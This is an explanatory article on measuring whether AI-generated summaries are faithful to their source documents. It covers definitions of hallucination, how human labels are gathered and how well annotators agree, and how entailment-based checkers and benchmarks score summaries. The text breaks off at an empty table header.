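# How Faithful AI-Generated Summaries Are to Their Source Documents

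## What does it mean for a summary to be faithful to its source?

Language models now summarise news stories, meetings, medical notes and court filings for people who mostly read the summary instead of the original, so these readers can't easily notice where the two disagree. Researchers call a summary *faithful* when its source document supports every statement in it, and they usually call an unsupported statement a *hallucination*.

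Faithfulness depends on how a summary relates to its source, whether or not the source is true. Agreement with the world is a separate property, called *factuality*. If a press release gives the wrong launch date for a product, a summary that repeats the date is still faithful. Silently correcting the date would make the summary factually right but unfaithful.

A statement in a summary can be unfaithful in two ways. A *contradicted* statement conflicts with the source, such as one that puts a meeting on Thursday when the source has it on Tuesday. An *unsupported* statement neither follows from the source nor conflicts with it. Many papers call contradicted statements *intrinsic* hallucinations and unsupported ones *extrinsic* hallucinations.

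A source can support a summary sentence that doesn't quote it. The sentence may paraphrase the source, or draw a conclusion that a reader of the source would accept as following from it, a relation known as *entailment*. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) writes this as D ⊨ s, meaning that the document D entails the summary sentence s. It defines a contradiction as D ⊨ ¬s, meaning that the document entails the sentence's denial. If neither holds, the document alone does not settle whether the sentence is true, and the sentence is unsupported.

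*Omission*, leaving out something important, is a different defect, and measures of faithfulness don't count it. One accurate sentence about a forty-page report is a perfectly faithful summary. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the metrics in *HALoGEN*, a set of hallucination tests covering nine tasks, don't measure whether a response contains everything it should. *AgenticSum* (2026), which concerns clinical notes, scores completeness separately from hallucination. A summary can also mislead through emphasis without containing a false statement.

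None of this vocabulary is fully settled. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* that definitions of hallucination vary with the task and the type of error, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes several overlapping schemes in use at the same time. Anyone comparing two published hallucination rates therefore has to check what each team counted.

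### How additions get into a summary

An *extractive* summariser copies sentences from the document, so it can add little. Language models usually write *abstractive* summaries, in new words. The model receives the document and an instruction, and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It picks one, appends it, and repeats the process until the summary is complete. These probabilities depend on both the document and everything the model learned in training, and the procedure doesn't record which influence produced a given word. After "the council in Bergen", the word "Norway" is likely even if the document never mentions the country, because the two names appear together in so many training texts. Such an addition may be harmless or even helpful, but the model can add a plausible but incorrect job title or year in the same way.

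### One summary, several verdicts

The following news item is invented, apart from the city.

> The city council in Bergen voted on Tuesday to close the harbour swimming pool for repairs. Engineers had found cracks in the pool's north wall in March. The work will begin in September and cost 14 million kroner. The pool will reopen in May. Councillor Ingrid Dahl, who voted against the plan, said that the closure would leave three school swimming clubs without a place to train. The council has not yet offered the clubs another pool.

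Suppose a model produces this summary, and suppose that no protest took place:

> The council in Bergen, on Norway's west coast, has voted to close the harbour pool for repairs. Parents protested outside the meeting, and the work will cost 40 million kroner. Councillor Ingrid Dahl voted against the plan.

The summary contains five *claims*, the smallest pieces that a reader can check separately. Three rules now in use each give a different error count.

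| Claim | Label | Source-only rule | Outside-knowledge rule | Contradictions-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council voted to close the pool for repairs | Supported | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Bergen is on Norway's west coast | Unsupported, true | Error | Accepted | Accepted |
| Parents protested outside the meeting | Unsupported, false | Error | Error | Accepted |
| The work will cost 40 million kroner | Contradicted | Error | Error | Error |
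| Dahl voted against the plan | Supported | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The summary also omits the stranded swimming clubs, arguably the detail that matters most to local families, and this omission doesn't show up in any column of the table.

The source-only rule is the strictest. Ravichander and colleagues apply it to summaries, counting any fact that the source does not entail as a hallucination, even if the fact is correct. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) in effect applies the same rule to financial summaries, because it instructs its grading model to flag any claim that the source contradicts or does not support.

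In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) define a genuine hallucination as a claim that no credible source can verify, so the remark about the west coast doesn't count as one. They argue that checking summaries only against the source treats deliberate, accurate background as fabrication, which puts human writers at a disadvantage. They compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five datasets. Under source-only checking, the human summaries scored below the models' average on just one dataset, a collection of science news, and their scores recovered once the team checked claims against outside knowledge. That was also the only dataset whose prompt invited explanations of technical terms, while the other four prompts forbade adding information.

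Whether a summary should add outside knowledge therefore depends largely on the instruction. Someone who asks for a plain-language account of a physics paper wants the explanations, but someone who asks what a contract contains does not want true statements about contract law mixed in, because they will mistake them for terms of the contract. The outside-knowledge rule also fails the contract reader in another way, since a summary can count as faithful under it even after replacing the document's mistaken figure with the right one.

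The most lenient column corresponds to *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), a method for comparing AI-written versions of research papers with the originals. It labels reasonable additions "neutral" and checks only contradictory claims a second time. The invented protest would probably count as neutral. *LongNovel* (2026), a test built on summaries of novels, is lenient in a different way. It accepts reasonable inferences and any cause that a summary gives for an event, whether direct, indirect or root.

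Ding and colleagues put true additions in a separate class, for sentences that follow from the document together with outside knowledge but not from the document alone. One example is a summary that credits the golfer Jack Nicklaus with six Masters titles when the article mentions only green jackets. Other schemes use labels such as "Benign" and "Questionable" for hard cases. Ding and colleagues labelled 2,044 summary sentences. Of those written by GPT-5, about 6% were plainly unfaithful, and another 16% either needed outside knowledge or had more than one reading. Counting both groups as unfaithful would raise GPT-5's rate to about 22%.

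### Counting claims, sentences or summaries

A *hallucination rate* is the share of claims, sentences or summaries that contain errors, and it depends as much on which unit is counted as on which rule defines an error. Under the source-only rule, the Bergen summary has errors in three of its five claims (60%) and two of its three sentences (67%), and the rate by summary is 100% because the only summary counted contains an error. If only contradictions count as errors, the rates are 20%, 33% and 100%.

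Most benchmarks that give each summary one label assume that a single unfaithful sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) describes this as taking the minimum of the sentences' labels (1 for faithful, 0 for unfaithful). Its results suggest that human annotators often behave as if they were averaging instead, and pass a summary that is mostly right. Ravichander and colleagues average explicitly, by taking the share of unsupported claims in each summary and reporting the mean across summaries.

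A simple formula connects the two kinds of rate. Let each claim be wrong with probability p, independently of the others. One claim is right with probability 1 − p, all n claims are right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and so the summary contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 1% and n = 10, the formula gives a 9.6% chance of an error. At the same rate per claim, a summary of 50 claims has an error about 39% of the time, and the rate would have to fall to about 0.1% to keep that figure under 5%. On short news articles, Ravichander and colleagues found that 3% of claims by GPT-4, now an old model, were unsupported. By the formula, that rate would mean an error in about 26% of ten-claim summaries.

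The formula is only a guide, because real errors are not independent. A model that mistakes one person for another early in a summary may get several later claims wrong for the same reason, and some documents are harder to summarize than others. Such clustering lowers the share of summaries that contain an error, for a given error rate per claim. If all the errors came from one document in ten, at a rate of 10% per claim, the overall rate would still be 1% of claims, but only 6.5% of ten-claim summaries would contain an error. If every bad summary were wrong in every claim, the share would be 1%. The share can't exceed 10%, which it reaches when no two errors fall in the same summary, so the 9.6% is close to the worst case.

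It is less clear how strongly errors cluster in practice. Zhang and colleagues treat sentences within a summary as correlated when they compute their margins of error. Ding and colleagues tested whether one unfaithful sentence makes the next more likely to be unfaithful, and found the dependence weak. This counts against the idea that errors mostly lead to further errors, though they could still cluster by document.

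The risk that a claim is unfaithful can also rise towards the end of a summary. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) divided long summaries into five equal parts and scored how well the source entailed the claims in each. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, summarising Wikipedia text of about 8,000 tokens, the score fell from 0.76 in the first part to 0.61 in the last. Most of the four models they tested showed some decline, but Mistral 7B largely did not. All four were small or are now dated. Where the pattern holds, the claims added by lengthening a summary are riskier than the earlier ones, so a rate of unfaithful claims measured on short summaries will underestimate the rate in long ones.

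### The 2020 study behind the terms

The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations in summaries comes from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020). The Google Research team sampled 500 articles from XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles, each paired with the one-sentence introduction its journalist wrote. They gathered five summaries of each sampled article, four from models trained on XSum and one from the journalist. Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 summaries alongside its article, marked the words the article did not support, and labelled each marked passage intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three annotators had marked at least one word in common.

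In a second round, annotators used Wikipedia and Google Search to check whether the hallucinated model summaries were true anyway. The table gives percentages of all 500 summaries from each writer. One summary can contain both types of hallucination.

| Writer of the summary | Any hallucination | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Hallucinated but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network that can copy words | 75.3 | 19.9 | 63.3 | 2.6 |
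| Convolutional network | 78.5 | 17.7 | 71.5 | 5.4 |
| Transformer trained from scratch | 79.3 | 19.1 | 68.1 | 4.6 |
| Transformer starting from the pretrained model BERT | 73.1 | 16.9 | 64.1 | 7.8 |
| BBC journalists | 76.9 | 7.4 | 73.1 | not checked |

The journalists' row explains much of what appears in the other rows. The journalists wrote their sentences to introduce the articles, so they included names, dates and titles that the articles did not repeat. Models trained on about 204,000 of these pairs of articles and sentences learned to add details too, but without the journalists' knowledge of the facts. Even for the best model, only about one in nine hallucinated summaries were true. Maynez and colleagues, who coined the terms, nonetheless argued that additions are acceptable when they are factual and improve the summary, which puts them on the tolerant side of the dispute over the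 Bergen example.

They also separated the two types a little differently from later writers, counting a hallucination as intrinsic if it misused material found in the document. For example, one model wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" because the article mentioned both Khan and the mayoralty, though it did not confirm that Khan had held the post. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026) uses the now common definition, in which intrinsic content contradicts the source. The intrinsic column above follows the earlier definition, so it is not exactly a contradiction rate.

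The study also found that ROUGE, the main automatic metric at the time, was a poor measure of faithfulness. ROUGE counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a human-written reference. Its rank correlation with the annotators' faithfulness judgements was between 0.16 and 0.20, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A classifier trained to recognise entailment did much better, though its correlation of 0.43 was still only moderate. One model's summary said that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had become mayor of London, when the article was about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination. That summary still scored 45.7 on the single-word version of ROUGE, above the best model's average of 38.4.

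These rates describe small models from before 2020, on a task whose training data rewarded adding information that was not in the source, and they do not carry over to current systems. They have also been misreported, as when *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala, 2026) cites the study for hallucinations in "over 30%" of summaries, less than half the real figure. The annotations are still used, and *Thomson* (2026) includes 1,250 of the labelled summaries in its tests of whether a model can recognise a hallucination.

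The balance between the two types of error has since shifted toward intrinsic errors. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 hallucinated claims from the better-performing models in their test, on news articles with longer summaries, and classed 83 as intrinsic and 17 as extrinsic. One small model, OLMo 7B, produced 11 of the 17 extrinsic claims.

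## How do people label unfaithful statements, and how far do they agree?

Researchers test *checkers*, automatic systems that assess whether a source supports a summary, by comparing their results with human labels. A checker's score is only as reliable as those labels. People label summaries in three main ways: they rate the whole summary, vote on each sentence, or mark the exact words that the source does not support.

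### Ratings, votes and marked passages

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected ratings of whole summaries, produced by 16 models for each of 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles. Five crowd workers and three experts scored each summary from 1 to 5 for consistency with the article, and separately for coherence, fluency and relevance. The experts, who had all written about summarisation, at first agreed with one another less than the crowd workers did. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.41 for the experts and 0.49 for the crowd workers. The experts then reviewed the scores that differed most, now able to see each other's scores, and alpha rose to 0.71. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that this could pull scores towards the first-round average. The 0.71 therefore partly reflects how well experts can settle disagreements,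 and is weaker evidence of how often they would agree independently.

Although the crowd workers started better, their labels weren't necessarily better. Their average scores barely correlated with the experts', and the workers tended to give a summary similar marks for all four qualities. For example, they marked down one accurate but repetitive summary for consistency, giving it 3.2 on average, while the experts gave it 5.0.

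Annotators have less to do at each step when they vote on single sentences. For *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) showed crowd workers an article and one summary sentence at a time, and asked them to vote yes or no on whether the sentence was consistent with the article. Three workers voted on each sentence. The resulting dataset, QAGS, has 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and 239 summaries of BBC articles from XSum. Agreement between workers (alpha) was 0.51 on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries and 0.34 on the XSum summaries, which depart further from the articles' wording. Workers also had to mark ungrammatical sentences as inconsistent, so some recorded errors may have nothing to do with the source.

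Wang and colleagues also put the journalist's introductory sentence back at the top of each BBC article before anyone judged the summaries. The annotators in the study by Maynez and colleagues judged summaries against the article without that sentence. A summary that repeated a detail found only in the introductory sentence could be labeled faithful in the first dataset and unfaithful in the second.

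Marking passages takes more work than labelling whole sentences or summaries, but it preserves more information. Marked words can later be converted into a label for the sentence or the summary, but such a label doesn't show which words were unsupported. RAGTruth, a dataset from 2024, has marked passages. According to Atasoy and colleagues, its annotators separated supported from unsupported text down to the word and gave reasons for the passages they marked. The dataset covers summarising, answering questions and turning structured data into prose, all tasks in which a model writes from supplied material. Because summaries are only one part of RAGTruth, a single rate for the whole dataset isn't a rate for summaries.

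People often disagree about where an error lies. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups of annotators marked errors in the same texts. In the better of two comparisons, the overlap between their marks had an F1 score of 0.34, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means a perfect match. When a match also required the same error type, the score fell to 0.20.

Ding and colleagues observed that annotators spent most of their time searching the document for evidence about a summary sentence, so the team used a tool that highlights likely passages when the annotator selects a sentence. A second annotator then reviewed every label, and the team flagged a label as a possible mistake if any of five language models disagreed with it.

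### From votes to one label

Tests of checkers usually need a single yes-or-no label for each summary, so the annotators' judgments have to be combined. Atasoy and colleagues, among others, use the conversions in *TRUE* (2022), which put 11 datasets into a common format. For SummEval, a summary counts as faithful only if all three experts gave it 5 for consistency. For QAGS, annotators judge each sentence by majority vote, and the summary counts as faithful only if every sentence passes. Wang and colleagues had originally averaged the sentence verdicts, so a summary with one unfaithful sentence out of three would have scored 0.67 rather than failing.

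The rule for combining annotators' judgments can greatly change the measured rate of unfaithful summaries. If one of three annotators objects to one sentence, the summary passes under the QAGS rule, which follows the majority, but fails under the SummEval rule, where a single score of 4 is enough to fail it. As an example, assume that each summary has three sentences, that three annotators each object to one sentence in ten at random, and that any objection lowers the summary's score below full marks. The probability that a summary receives no objections is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, so the SummEval rule labels 61% of summaries unfaithful. Under the QAGS rule, a sentence fails only if at least two annotators object, which has a probability of 2.8%, so only about 8% of summaries fail. Real annotators tend to object to the same sentences, which would narrow this gap.

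The rule for combining annotators' labels also changes the hallucination rate on real data. Maynez and colleagues counted a word as hallucinated only if all three annotators agreed, and found hallucinations in 76.6% of their summaries. *TRUE* uses the same annotations but takes a majority vote on whether each summary contains any hallucination, which gives a rate of 89.8%.

The rule does not explain every difference between datasets. Under the converted labels, 18.4% of SummEval summaries are unfaithful, compared with 51.9% of the QAGS summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, even though SummEval has the stricter rule. This gap is at least partly due to which systems wrote the summaries. All 235 of those QAGS summaries came from one 2018 system, and SummEval's experts gave that system an average of 4.25 for consistency, the third-lowest score among the systems they rated. Most of the others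 scored above 4.8.

If all the annotators overlook an error, no method of combining their votes can recover it. Zhang and colleagues, who found that people tend to pass summaries that are mostly right, searched four benchmarks for summaries that people had labelled faithful but that contained a sentence all five of the language models they used rejected. On HaluEval, the largest benchmark, 14% of the summaries labelled faithful fell into this group. The team reread 27 of the rejected sentences from HaluEval and confirmed 24 as real errors. Some of these were probably leftover web-page text, which the team found to be common in HaluEval. On the other benchmarks, the team confirmed between 50% and 79% of the sentences they reread, in samples of only 10 to 28.

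### FaithBench and its borderline labels

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave annotators more than two labels to choose from. Its summaries came from a public leaderboard of hallucination rates run by Vectara, the company largely behind the project. The team ran five checkers on summaries from ten models and kept 115 source articles for which the checkers disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. They then dropped articles that needed specialist knowledge of European sports, contradicted themselves, or contained stray captions and advertisements, which left 75 articles and 750 summaries.

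Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, labelled the summaries, with two or three people reading each one. They marked suspect passages and gave each a label. *Unwanted* passages either contradict the article or add something that is neither supported nor true. *Benign* passages are clearly hallucinations, but common sense or outside knowledge supports them and a reader would accept them. *Questionable* passages are those that some people would call hallucinations and others would not. Each summary takes the worst label given to any of its passages, with Unwanted the worst, then Questionable, then Benign. A summary with no marked passages is *Consistent*.

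Agreement depended on which labels were compared. Alpha was 0.749 for Consistent against Unwanted, and 0.679 with Benign as a third class. It fell to 0.582 when Questionable was the third class and Benign counted as Consistent. All three figures were measured after the annotators had discussed their disagreements, though they were free to keep a label they felt sure of. Before the discussion, alpha was sometimes as low as 0, even among specialists.

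The table shows the percentage of each model's 75 summaries that count as hallucinated, first counting only passages labeled Unwanted, then also counting those with milder labels.

| Model | Unwanted | Plus Questionable | Plus Benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0 | 53.3 | 66.7 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.0 | 53.3 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.0 | 54.7 | 68.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0 | 61.3 | 82.7 |
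| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.3 | 66.7 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.0 | 64.0 | 69.3 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 65.3 | 74.7 | 80.0 |
| Command R | 68.0 | 84.0 | 92.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.3 | 77.3 | 84.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73.3 | 78.7 | 85.3 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ties for third place if only Unwanted passages count, but drops to seventh if Benign ones count too, because about a fifth of its summaries had a benign addition but nothing worse. Counting Benign passages also moves GPT-3.5-Turbo ahead of GPT-4o. The order at the top shouldn't carry much weight, since only three summaries separate those two models in the first column.

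These rates don't show how often the models hallucinate on ordinary documents. The team left out articles on which the checkers mostly agreed, including easy ones that a model summarises without trouble. Some of the source passages were also designed to confuse models, for example by mixing facts about two people in the same profession. Bao and colleagues warn that even the ranking may not hold for all summaries. The same selection makes the checkers seem less accurate, and the best of them reached a balanced accuracy of only 62%, where guessing would give 50%. The articles are also short, half of them between 106 and 380 words, and newer models have since replaced all ten of those tested.

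### Two newer models against the old labels

Atasoy and colleagues used language models to look for labeling mistakes in SummEval and in the CNN and Daily Mail part of QAGS. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash read each article with its summary, gave a verdict and a reason for it, and copied out the first unsupported passage they found, if any. At least one model's verdict differed from the original label on 41 of the 235 QAGS summaries and 242 of the 1,600 in SummEval.

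Two members of the team then relabeled all 41 QAGS conflicts and the first 100 from SummEval. Working independently at first, they agreed on 87.8% of the QAGS cases and 83% of the SummEval cases. Where both models had contradicted the original label, the final judgment matched the models in 15 of 21 QAGS cases (71%) and 55 of 63 SummEval cases (87%). The labels from SummEval's experts thus fared no better than those from the QAGS crowd workers, whom Atasoy and colleagues mistakenly describe as experts.

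The adjudicators were much more willing to change a label from faithful to unfaithful than the reverse. When both models rated a summary unfaithful but the old label was faithful, the adjudicators agreed with the models in 43 of 44 cases across the two datasets. In the reverse case, they agreed with the models in 27 of 40. Replacing the old labels with the new verdicts raised the share of unfaithful summaries from 51.9% to 56.2% in QAGS, and from 18.4% to 20.5% in SummEval, where 142 conflicts kept their old labels. It also raised both models' measured accuracy.

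This procedure may have favoured the models. The adjudicators were blind only to each other's judgements. They saw the old label, without any argument for it, next to each model's reason and quoted passage, and Atasoy and colleagues accept that this may have influenced them. If discussion failed to settle a disagreement, the team took a majority vote among the old label, the two adjudicators and the two models, so an unresolved split between the adjudicators would have gone the models' way whenever both models opposed the old label. The adjudicators also used their own definitions of hallucination, so some of their corrections may reflect a stricter standard than the original annotators intended.

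Even so, checking one quoted passage against an article of about 360 words is fairly easy, and persuasion alone seems unlikely to account for 43 of 44 cases. A fairer test would hide who gave each verdict, or supply an argument for both sides. It would also include some summaries on which the old label and both models agreed. Atasoy and colleagues treated those labels as correct, so any mistake all three shared is still in the data.

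### True additions that count as errors

A label can also be wrong because the text was compared with an unsuitable reference. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, studied short factual questions. Many benchmarks label a model's answer to such questions by comparing it with a brief reference answer. One question was which city the River Yarra flows through. The model answered Melbourne and added that it is the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. The reference answer was just "Melbourne", so GPT-5 mini, told to flag any claim the reference did not support, labeled this correct answer a hallucination.

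To measure how much such additions matter, the team took 140 answers that two human annotators had both judged free of factual errors. Another model then deleted everything but the core answer, without changing the remaining words. After people checked the cuts, the team excluded two answers. GPT-5 mini wrongly flagged 73 of the 138 full answers (52.9%) but only 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). Additions were therefore a major cause of the false positives, though evidently not the only one.

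Changing the instruction had a similar effect. When Valjakka and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to flag only contradictions and false details in a larger set of 900 answers, its false positives fell from 255 to 58, but the number of real errors it missed rose from 15 to 66.

It is a mistake to flag these additions when a benchmark is meant to measure whether answers are true, because the one-word reference was not written as a complete list of true statements about Melbourne. A summary, however, is usually meant to report only what is in its source document, and Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness is often the intended standard for summaries. By that standard, a true addition is an error unless the instruction invited background information. But checking a summary against a short human-written reference summary instead of the document repeats the original mistake, because the document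 may well contain details that the reference leaves out.

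## How do entailment checkers decide whether a claim is supported?

An entailment model takes two texts, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and gives three probabilities that add up to 1: that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (*neutral*). If the premise is the opening sentence of the Bergen news item, a good model should rate "The harbour pool needs repairs" as entailed, "The council voted to keep the pool open" as contradicted, and "Parents protested outside the meeting" as neutral. An entailment checker runs such a model with source text as the premise and summary text as the hypothesis. Most checkers use only the probability of entailment, because the source doesn't support a claim that is neutral or contradicted.

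Early attempts to run these models on whole articles failed. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019), two models trained on standard entailment and fact-checking data reached a balanced accuracy of about 52% when comparing a summary sentence with a full news article. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an entailment model compared a four-sentence document with a three-sentence summary, each as a single block. The model put the probability of entailment at 0.91, although nothing in the document supported the summary's last sentence.

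### Scoring a summary piece by piece

Laban and colleagues therefore split both texts. Their checker cuts the source into chunks (here, single sentences) and the summary into sentences, and runs the entailment model on every pair. Let eᵢⱼ be the probability that chunk i entails summary sentence j. The support for sentence j is the score of its best chunk,

sⱼ = maxᵢ eᵢⱼ,

and the score of a summary with n sentences is the average support,

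(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n.

A stricter version replaces the average with the minimum, so that the worst-supported sentence sets the score. These are the entailment probabilities for the same document and summary:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
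| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Best support | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The sentence scores average 0.67, and the lowest is 0.04. With a threshold of 0.5, the summary passes if the checker uses the average and fails if it uses the minimum. Using the minimum gives the correct result here and matches how most benchmarks label summaries. Averaging gets worse as summaries get longer. If nine sentences score 0.98 and a tenth scores 0.04, the average is still 0.89.

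On six sets of human-labelled news summaries, Laban and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 72.1% with the average score and 68.8% with the minimum. One likely reason is that the entailment model makes mistakes, and with the minimum, a single wrongly low score is enough to fail a good summary. If the model gave wrongly low scores to 5% of supported sentences, independently, the minimum would fail 14% of faithful three-sentence summaries and 40% of faithful ten-sentence ones. The average would also match the human labels better if annotators passed summaries that were mostly right.

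Someone also has to choose the threshold, and the best choice varies with the type of summary. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, found that the best thresholds were higher for summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles than for the freer, one-sentence XSum summaries. Many published scores come from thresholds tuned on labelled examples from the same dataset as the test, but people checking their own documents rarely have such examples. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a checker of the same name, compared tuned and fixed thresholds across ten datasets. One version of SummaC averaged 71.3% with tuned thresholds but 62.1% with a fixed one, while the best MiniCheck model's average fell by only 0.4 points.

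### How much of the source to compare at once

Kryściński and colleagues argued against comparing single sentences, because a summary sentence may draw on several passages, and a pronoun in the source may refer to someone named much earlier. Their checker, FactCC, compares each summary sentence with the entire article. SummaC instead compares individual source sentences with individual summary sentences, and its results show that the best choice depends on the entailment model. With a model trained only on MNLI, a standard entailment dataset, balanced accuracy rose from 56.4% for whole texts to 70.3% for sentence pairs. With a model also trained on VitaminC, a fact-verification dataset, both methods scored 72.1%, and comparing the whole document with one summary sentence at a time scored 73.1%. Splitting the source therefore seems to have made up for a weakness in the model trained only on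 MNLI.

A second version of SummaC uses all the entailment scores for a summary sentence, not just the best match. It sorts the scores into 50 bins, and a small trained layer turns this distribution into one number. This raised accuracy to 74.4% but made the result harder to trace to a particular source sentence.

AlignScore, from 2023, uses larger pieces of the source. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), it cuts the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, scores each summary sentence against every chunk, keeps the best score for each sentence, and averages those scores. Each chunk holds several sentences, so the model can combine neighbouring facts. AlignScore's developers also trained it on far more varied material, about 4.7 million examples that include paraphrases, questions with answers, and search results as well as entailment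 pairs.

### Where the training examples come from

People label summaries slowly and often disagree, so most of these checkers were trained on examples generated by software. For FactCC, Kryściński and colleagues used rules to alter sentences from news articles. They produced supported claims by translating a sentence into another language and back, and unsupported ones by swapping a name, number or pronoun, or adding "not". One swap changed a $12.6 million lien to a $3.45 million one. FactCC scored 74% on 503 hand-labelled summary sentences, compared with about 52% for ordinary entailment models.

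Such altered copies don't look much like the errors in more freely written summaries. *TrueTeacher* (Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues, 2023) trained the same 11-billion-parameter model on different kinds of data and compared the results by ROC-AUC, the probability that a checker scores a random faithful summary above a random unfaithful one. Guessing scores 50%, and the measure needs no threshold. Trained on FactCC's examples, the model scored 81.2% on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, which those examples were made from, but only 65.1% on XSum. Trained on ordinary entailment pairs, it scored 85.0% on XSum.

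TrueTeacher trains a checker on real errors made by summarisation models. Gekhman and colleagues had five models of different sizes summarise news articles, then used a language model with 540 billion parameters to label each of the 1.4 million summaries. It labelled 68% of the smallest model's summaries inconsistent and 14% of the largest model's. A checker trained on these labels and on entailment data scored 87.8% on five news datasets, while the much larger model that supplied the labels scored 84.9%. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the smaller model did better because it specialised in one task and was trained on articles and summaries like those in the test.

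MiniCheck's developers instead constructed cases that were difficult for earlier checkers. They gave GPT-4 a fact and had it write two sentences that establish the fact only when read together. For the fact "The pool will be shut for about eight months", one sentence could say that the pool closes in September and the other that it reopens in May. GPT-4 then wrote one document containing both sentences and another that omitted one of them, so that it no longer supported the fact. The developers also deleted sentences from real articles and relabelled the claims that depended on them. In a hand check of 80 of the resulting examples, about one label in five was wrong.

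Training on 14,000 of these constructed examples and 21,000 difficult entailment pairs still gave MiniCheck, a 770-million-parameter checker, an average balanced accuracy of 74.7% on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten datasets, four of which consist of summaries. Without the constructed examples, the same model scored 59.9%. AlignScore scored 70.4% and GPT-4 scored 75.3%, but running GPT-4 on the 13,000 test items cost $107, compared with 24 cents for MiniCheck.

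Question-answering checkers are the main alternative to entailment checkers. They generate questions from the summary, answer each one separately from the source and the summary, and count how often the answers differ. A summary that wrongly puts the repairs at 40 million kroner would fail on "How much will the work cost?" Some versions, such as QuestEval, also generate questions from the source, so they can detect omissions. In the tests by Laban and colleagues, QuestEval scored 69.4% overall, five points below the better version of SummaC, though it did best on two of the six datasets. It was also slower, processing 23 documents a minute against more than 430 for SummaC, because it runs several models in sequence.

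### HHEM

Vectara's leaderboard checks summaries with the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM). HHEM takes the source as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis, and returns a score from 0 (probably hallucinated) to 1 (consistent with the source). The free version, HHEM-2.1-Open, has about 110 million parameters. According to Familiar Tools' *HHEM-2.1-Open (ONNX)*, a repackaged release, it is a small language model, FLAN-T5-base, with a classification layer on top. Vectara keeps most details of the model's training confidential.

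HHEM is meant to measure faithfulness rather than factuality. Vectara's *hallucination evaluation model* page suggests trying the premise "The capital of France is Berlin" with the hypothesis "The capital of France is Paris", a true statement that the checker should reject. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* announcement describes a summary of a short text about the film *Boyhood* that added the names of a director and two writers that were not in the text. The first version of HHEM gave the summary 0.98, and version 2.1 gave it 0.26. This is one example chosen by the company selling the product, so it mostly shows what kind of error the newer version is supposed to catch.

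Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* comparison says the leaderboard now runs on HHEM-2.3, a commercial model that performs significantly better than the free HHEM-2.1-Open. Accuracy figures for the free model therefore can't be applied directly to the current leaderboard.

### How accurate the checkers are

A checker's score depends heavily on which model wrote the summaries. Tang and colleagues combined nine labelled datasets into a benchmark called AggreFact and divided the summaries by the age of the model that wrote them. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, checkers' balanced accuracy dropped by about ten points from the oldest models' summaries to those of the newest, which were then fine-tuned models such as BART and T5. The simpler version of SummaC fell from 76.3% to 63.3%. Most of the labelled summaries came from older models, which made obvious mistakes such as repetition, so overall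 scores overstated how well the checkers worked on newer models. The XSum results were more mixed. The team also had to settle by hand the labels of 100 summaries that appeared in two of the datasets with opposite labels.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared seven fine-tuned checkers on four datasets. These were the newest group from AggreFact, the summaries in RAGTruth, summaries of council meetings from TofuEval, and the Consistent and Unwanted summaries from FaithBench. Each checker judged the summaries whole and also claim by claim, after a language model had split them into claims. Each cell of the table gives the balanced accuracy claim by claim, then for whole summaries.

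| Checker (parameters) | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
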